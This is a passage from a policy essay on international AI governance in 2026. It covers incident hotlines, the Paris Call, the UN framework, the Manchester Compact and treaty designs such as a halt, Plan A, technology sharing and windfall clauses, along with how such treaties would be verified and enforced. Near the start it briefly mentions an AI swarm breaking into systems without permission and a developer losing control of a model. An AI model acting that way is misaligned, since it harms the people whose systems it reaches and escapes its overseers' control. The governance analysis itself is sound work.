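An AI channel could prevent the same kind of mistake. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that one country could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. If the swarm in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had broken into a Chinese power company instead, China might have suspected the US government, and a quick message could have stopped it from retaliating.

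Johnson gave away almost nothing, because the Soviets could see the aircraft for themselves. A useful warning about AI would reveal much more:

- The developer has lost control of a model, or someone has stolen it.
- The model can break into a particular kind of system.
- It used specific software flaws, which the other country could exploit before anyone repairs them.
- The developer noticed the problem in a certain way, or failed to notice it for weeks.

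The country with the better models gives up more by sharing technical details, since its rival can learn from what those models do. American officials will be especially reluctant to share them with China. In a memo mentioned in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. A short alert could leave out most of the details, but the other side would then have less reason to believe it. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.

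Embarrassment is another reason to stay silent. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. A cyberattack by an AI system can be easier to hide than radiation because it can look like the work of ordinary criminals.

Suppose that reporting an incident does a government 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that hiding it does 30 units if the other side finds out. The government then does better to report only if the chance of discovery is greater than one in three. If each side promised not to impose sanctions over incidents that the other reported promptly, and this reduced the harm from reporting to 5 units, the chance would only need to exceed one in six. Better tools for tracing attacks would also encourage reporting, by making discovery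 more likely.

A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, which is far too slow for a warning meant to stop retaliation. The other government then has to answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

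A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent than the hotline. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. A similar agreement on AI might cover any system that attacks another country's networks without the developer's permission. Two governments could define such incidents without agreeing on anything else about AI.

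Even a reliable channel wouldn't slow the race. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly ninefold between then and 1986, even though the hotline worked throughout. Early contact may have helped the two countries agree to limit some of their missiles in 1972, but that was nine years after the hotline opened. Frontier developers expect the most dangerous stage of AI much sooner than nine years from now.

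### The Paris Call, the Manchester Compact and the UN

Other governments tried to go further. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

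Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council attempt to make it binding.

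On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Britain will seek the compact in 2027, during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

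| Initiative in 2026 | Who has joined | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI declaration, February | 35 countries, without the United States or China | Non-binding principles |
| Washington summit, September | The United States and China | Talks and an incident channel |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies, without the United States or China | Some outside testing and shared alerts |
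| UN call, November | Nobody yet | A global framework with independent oversight |
| Manchester Compact, November | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks |

The only arrangement that both the United States and China have joined is the least demanding one. Countries with little chance of building human-level AI first have different incentives, because they share the danger but would get little of the benefit. They lose almost nothing by calling for restraint, which could require the two leading countries to give up a military or commercial advantage.

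How much an agreement demands can't be the whole explanation, though. The Paris Call required very little, and Google and Meta stayed out of it even though six weeks earlier they had signed the White House Accord, which has more specific requirements. A company has more to fear from refusing its own government, which buys its products and can restrict its exports, than from refusing France. The Trump administration also objects to international rules on principle, and Stan reports that it has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

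That is a serious obstacle for Burnham, because the G20 works by consensus. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. Waiting protects British companies from rules that their competitors don't face. But it also makes the law depend partly on countries that have so far refused to accept any limits, even though the British government wants restraint.

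## Treaty proposals that try to change what racing pays

Governments have found it easier to agree to talk about AI than to agree to limit it. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, if one side races while the other holds back, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3. A treaty can make restraint more attractive by changing any of these payoffs, and researchers have proposed four main ways to do it.

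| Design | Payoff it changes |
|---|---|
| A halt | Lowers the 5, because inspectors find a lone racer and other states stop it |
| A conditional slowdown | Lowers the 5 and keeps the 3 high, because development that passes checks can continue |
| Technology in exchange for restraint | Raises the 3 for the side that is behind |
| A shared prize | Lowers the 5 and raises the 0, because the winner gives part of its profits away |

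### A halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

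The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, states ban the training run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone can train freely.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

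These limits are strict enough to outlaw training a new model with as much computation as DeepSeek used for R1, about 4 × 10^24 operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the numbers in a similar draft best guesses.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. But better algorithms weaken both limits, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 240 in five years.

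| Years from now | Operations needed to match a 10^24 model of today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

In a little more than four years, better algorithms could let a developer match a model at today's banned level without needing approval. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better general-purpose algorithms too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Progress can also come suddenly, which leaves less warning than steady improvement would. The transformer design behind today's language models cut the computation needed by a factor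 of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

If a country breaks the agreement, the others start with diplomacy and sanctions and can then disrupt its AI projects. Scher and colleagues admit that this might fail. States would keep their existing chips, so a country that withdrew could restart quickly. If states scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but scrapping them would cost far more than keeping them. A government could also run a secret project that inspectors miss. In mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

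Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained an AI that could automate much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. As of late 2026, models already do part of this research, so a halt that began now would probably need the more invasive controls that the draft avoids.

### Two conditional slowdowns

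A joint halt to AI development would still give up most of the benefits of better AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop development only when there is evidence of danger. A training run above a computing threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could then pause the project if it found the risk unacceptable. A developer would gain less by skimping on safety, because it would earn nothing from a model that failed its audit.

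The threshold would be hard to agree on, since the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The audits are a bigger weakness, because small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests can't certify a model as safe. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help someone build a weapon, but a model that passes might not be able to either.

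The treaty therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Developers can continue after an unclear result if auditors must prove that the model is dangerous, but not if developers must prove that it is safe. Because the tests are so imprecise, the burden of proof probably matters more than the exact threshold.

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a more detailed slowdown called Plan A. It is a year-by-year scenario of what the forecasting group thinks governments should do, and it delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview that there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan (Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026). He and his co-authors see a 5–20% chance that governments adopt something like it.

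In the story, the United States and China declare their data centres and pause all new training. They later resume training under a ceiling on AI capabilities, which both raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling when AI is about as good as top human experts, and they use that AI to work on alignment for as long as that takes.

Plan A makes racing less rewarding mainly by ending secret research. Under *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement by the same group, data centres that serve customers can keep most conversations private, but those that train new models must record what researchers do. Anyone in the world can ask to see the algorithms, code and experiments. Only the models' weights, some training data and a few other details stay secret.

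Suppose a company is considering a new kind of AI that performs better but reasons in a form people can't read. Today the company has a reason to build it before a rival does. Under Plan A, rivals would see the method immediately, so the company would accept more danger for almost no advantage. This matches Gan's result for open publication.

Publication also helps secret projects that violate the treaty. The supplement very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites they couldn't leave. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and expects outside experts to catch mistakes that a few officials would miss.

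Model weights are harder to keep secret than the plan implies. The plan limits the data leaving a training site to about 1 megabyte a second, but someone could still send out a 10-terabyte model in under four months. The limit therefore works only if someone also notices what is being sent.

Supporters of a halt and of Plan A disagree mainly about how long a treaty can last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write some of the plan, points out that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026 and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran collapsed much sooner. If an AI treaty is also likely to collapse, it makes sense to build AI that helps with safety research while the treaty lasts. The AI Futures Project concedes that a full stop is better if the treaty is stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety,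 according to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

### How inspectors would check

All of these treaties need verification, which has four steps:

1. Inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. They also follow new chips from the few factories that make them.
2. They look for undeclared data centres using sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise visits.
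3. They check what the chips did. A developer could log a training run and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the calculation and compare the results.
4. They protect secrets by using a checking program that both sides have read. It runs inside the data centre and reports only whether the developer followed the rules.

If a developer falsified 1% of its log, inspectors who reran 300 randomly chosen parts of the logged work would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry (1 − 0.99^300). But they can check only the work in the log, so they also need to know that no chips were doing unlogged work.

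*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Chips could also report their location, but Scher and colleagues warn that an owner could refuse to install the software update this requires. Governments already have most of the tools for finding large hidden sites. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. But both figures are the group's own, and a state would have years to prepare hiding places.

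Methods for checking a training run without learning its secrets are at an earlier stage. Lawfare describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, in which the parties could inspect the checking code before using it. The demonstration is encouraging, but Anthropic was cooperating, and a government trying to cheat would attack the checking system itself.

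*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres. Many pieces still need extensive work, a caveat that *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, a simplified account, includes at his request. The think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that the US government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that nobody has one yet. Chips with built-in, tamper-resistant rules, described in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, are further off.

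*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, a tiny part of what companies spend on data centres. But Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to prepare, and in July Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

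### Technology in exchange for restraint

A treaty can also reward the weaker side for staying in it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain like the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites and helps them use the technology safely.

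In the model, two states do research until one makes a breakthrough, which permanently benefits that state and harms the other. Research by either side can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

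The laggard gets better technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Fewer accidents happen because only one side is experimenting.

Sharing technology can sustain an agreement not to race where cash payments would fail. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap keeps growing until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing while it still had a chance. Expecting this, the leader would stop paying even earlier. By this reasoning, the deal collapses before it starts. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

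But the gap has to be the right size. The table shows one of Stafford and Trager's examples. The chances of winning follow from their assumptions that each side has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and that each advance at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough.

| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Races | Would share |
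| 2 | 24% | Accepts the deal | Shares |
| 3 | 17% | Would accept | Refuses to share |

In this example, a deal to share works only when the laggard is two steps behind the leader. A laggard one step behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one three steps behind is too weak for the leader to bother sharing with. Higher stakes can help, because they make the leader more afraid of a race. If losing hurt only a quarter as much in this example, the leader wouldn't share at any gap. When everyday AI advances are worth little, however, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because a distant laggard gives up without being offered a share.

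Nobody can measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in the model's units, so nobody can use the model to tell whether the gap is the right size. The bargain can survive even if one side can't see whether the other is cheating, but mainly when the breakthrough is probably far away. That is a serious limitation if human-level AI is only a few years off.

The nuclear record is encouraging but mixed. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The United States and the Soviet Union added the promise of civilian nuclear technology to the Non-Proliferation Treaty after other countries objected to the first draft, which offered them little in return. But many countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

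AI technology is also harder to divide into parts that are safe to share and parts that are not. A country with a power reactor still has to build a bomb, whereas an older frontier model can itself help a country that is behind build a more advanced one. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to AI models and a share of the new wealth, but not the models' weights.

### Sharing the prize

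Companies could make losing the race less bad by agreeing to share extreme profits. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise to donate a large share of any such profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the 2013 race model, where it works by lowering enmity.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0.2 to its rival. Now suppose both have promised to give away half the prize, and each values a dollar given to good causes at 80 cents.

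- The winner gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.
- The rival gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Dividing the new gap by the winner's payoff of 0.9 gives an enmity of 0.44. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so it rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

| Share given away | Winner's payoff | Rival's payoff | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
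|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0% | 0.84 |

The leader does better by promising more, because a smaller prize it is likely to enjoy is worth more than a large one it will probably destroy. This holds only if the leader cares enough about the causes it would donate to. If it valued a donated dollar at only 20 cents, giving away half would reduce the chance of disaster only to 70% and lower its expected payoff to 0.18, so it wouldn't sign.

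Every competitor also has to join, because one that stayed out could keep the whole prize while benefiting from the others' promises. The clause could therefore take effect only once all of them have signed.

The main doubt is whether the winner would pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead, but a company that has already won no longer needs its rivals to be careful, and it may be rich and powerful enough to obstruct a court case. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was a similar promise, and the company later removed it.

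Companies could make the promise more believable by giving shares to an independent foundation before anyone wins. The foundation would then already own part of the winner and wouldn't have to sue for it. But a windfall clause does nothing about military rivalry, because a government can't give away part of a decisive strategic advantage the way a company can give away shares.

### Cheating near the end

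A treaty can become more fragile the longer it lasts. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that Plan A limits improvements to algorithms while the world keeps building data centres. He estimates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes runaway AI research about five times as fast. Runaway research that would have taken a year at the start of the treaty would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

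A cheat could therefore finish before inspectors understood what was happening. Honest governments would know this and might cheat first out of fear. Davidson leans towards freezing the construction of chips and data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly. That would remove much of the danger, but algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, and the resulting AI might be harder to understand. *Additional Research for Plan A* lists a version that mainly limits computing power as an open research question. Davidson's argument for starting with a construction freeze is persuasive because governments could add data centres later much more easily than they could destroy them.

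### Punishing a winner

Plan A would deter cheating through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival government to keep running. If either side broke the treaty, both would lose their new data centres.

A threat deters only as much as the other side believes it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the temptation to cheat is worth 2, so a penalty of 10 deters cheating only if the cheat thinks it is more than 20% likely. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out such a threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Destruction would leave China worse placed, because its computing power would fall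 from about half of America's to a tenth. The United States might also have copied its new AI elsewhere by then.

To prevent a quick recovery, each side would have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots too, which could make up most of the economy by the late 2030s. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the punishment without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone checked it. Punishment is more plausible early in the treaty, when each side has less to lose and more time to respond.

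### Enforcement and war

Enforcing a treaty could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Under the halt, this could happen if sanctions fail and a nuclear power keeps building. Plan A reduces the risk by putting the targets in third countries, where a government can destroy empty buildings without attacking its rival's territory. Agreed rules also make such an attack less of a surprise than it would be under deterrence by sabotage. The host countries, Canada and Mongolia, would still be taking a large risk on behalf of others.

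*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one of Plan A's scenes, the American and Chinese presidents argue and threaten each other over a new training method until they agree to ban it. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might amount to no more than a disagreement among experts. A government might also destroy its rival's computers to gain some unrelated advantage. In a reply, one of Plan A's authors welcomed suggestions for better rules but maintained that even the loose version of the plan would be safer than an open race.

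The critic is right that governments are unlikely to sign without such rules. The treaty could send disputes to a joint panel that must rule by a deadline, and penalties could start small. For example, a government could spend a week withholding the permission its rival's chips need to run, then switch them back on if the alarm was false.
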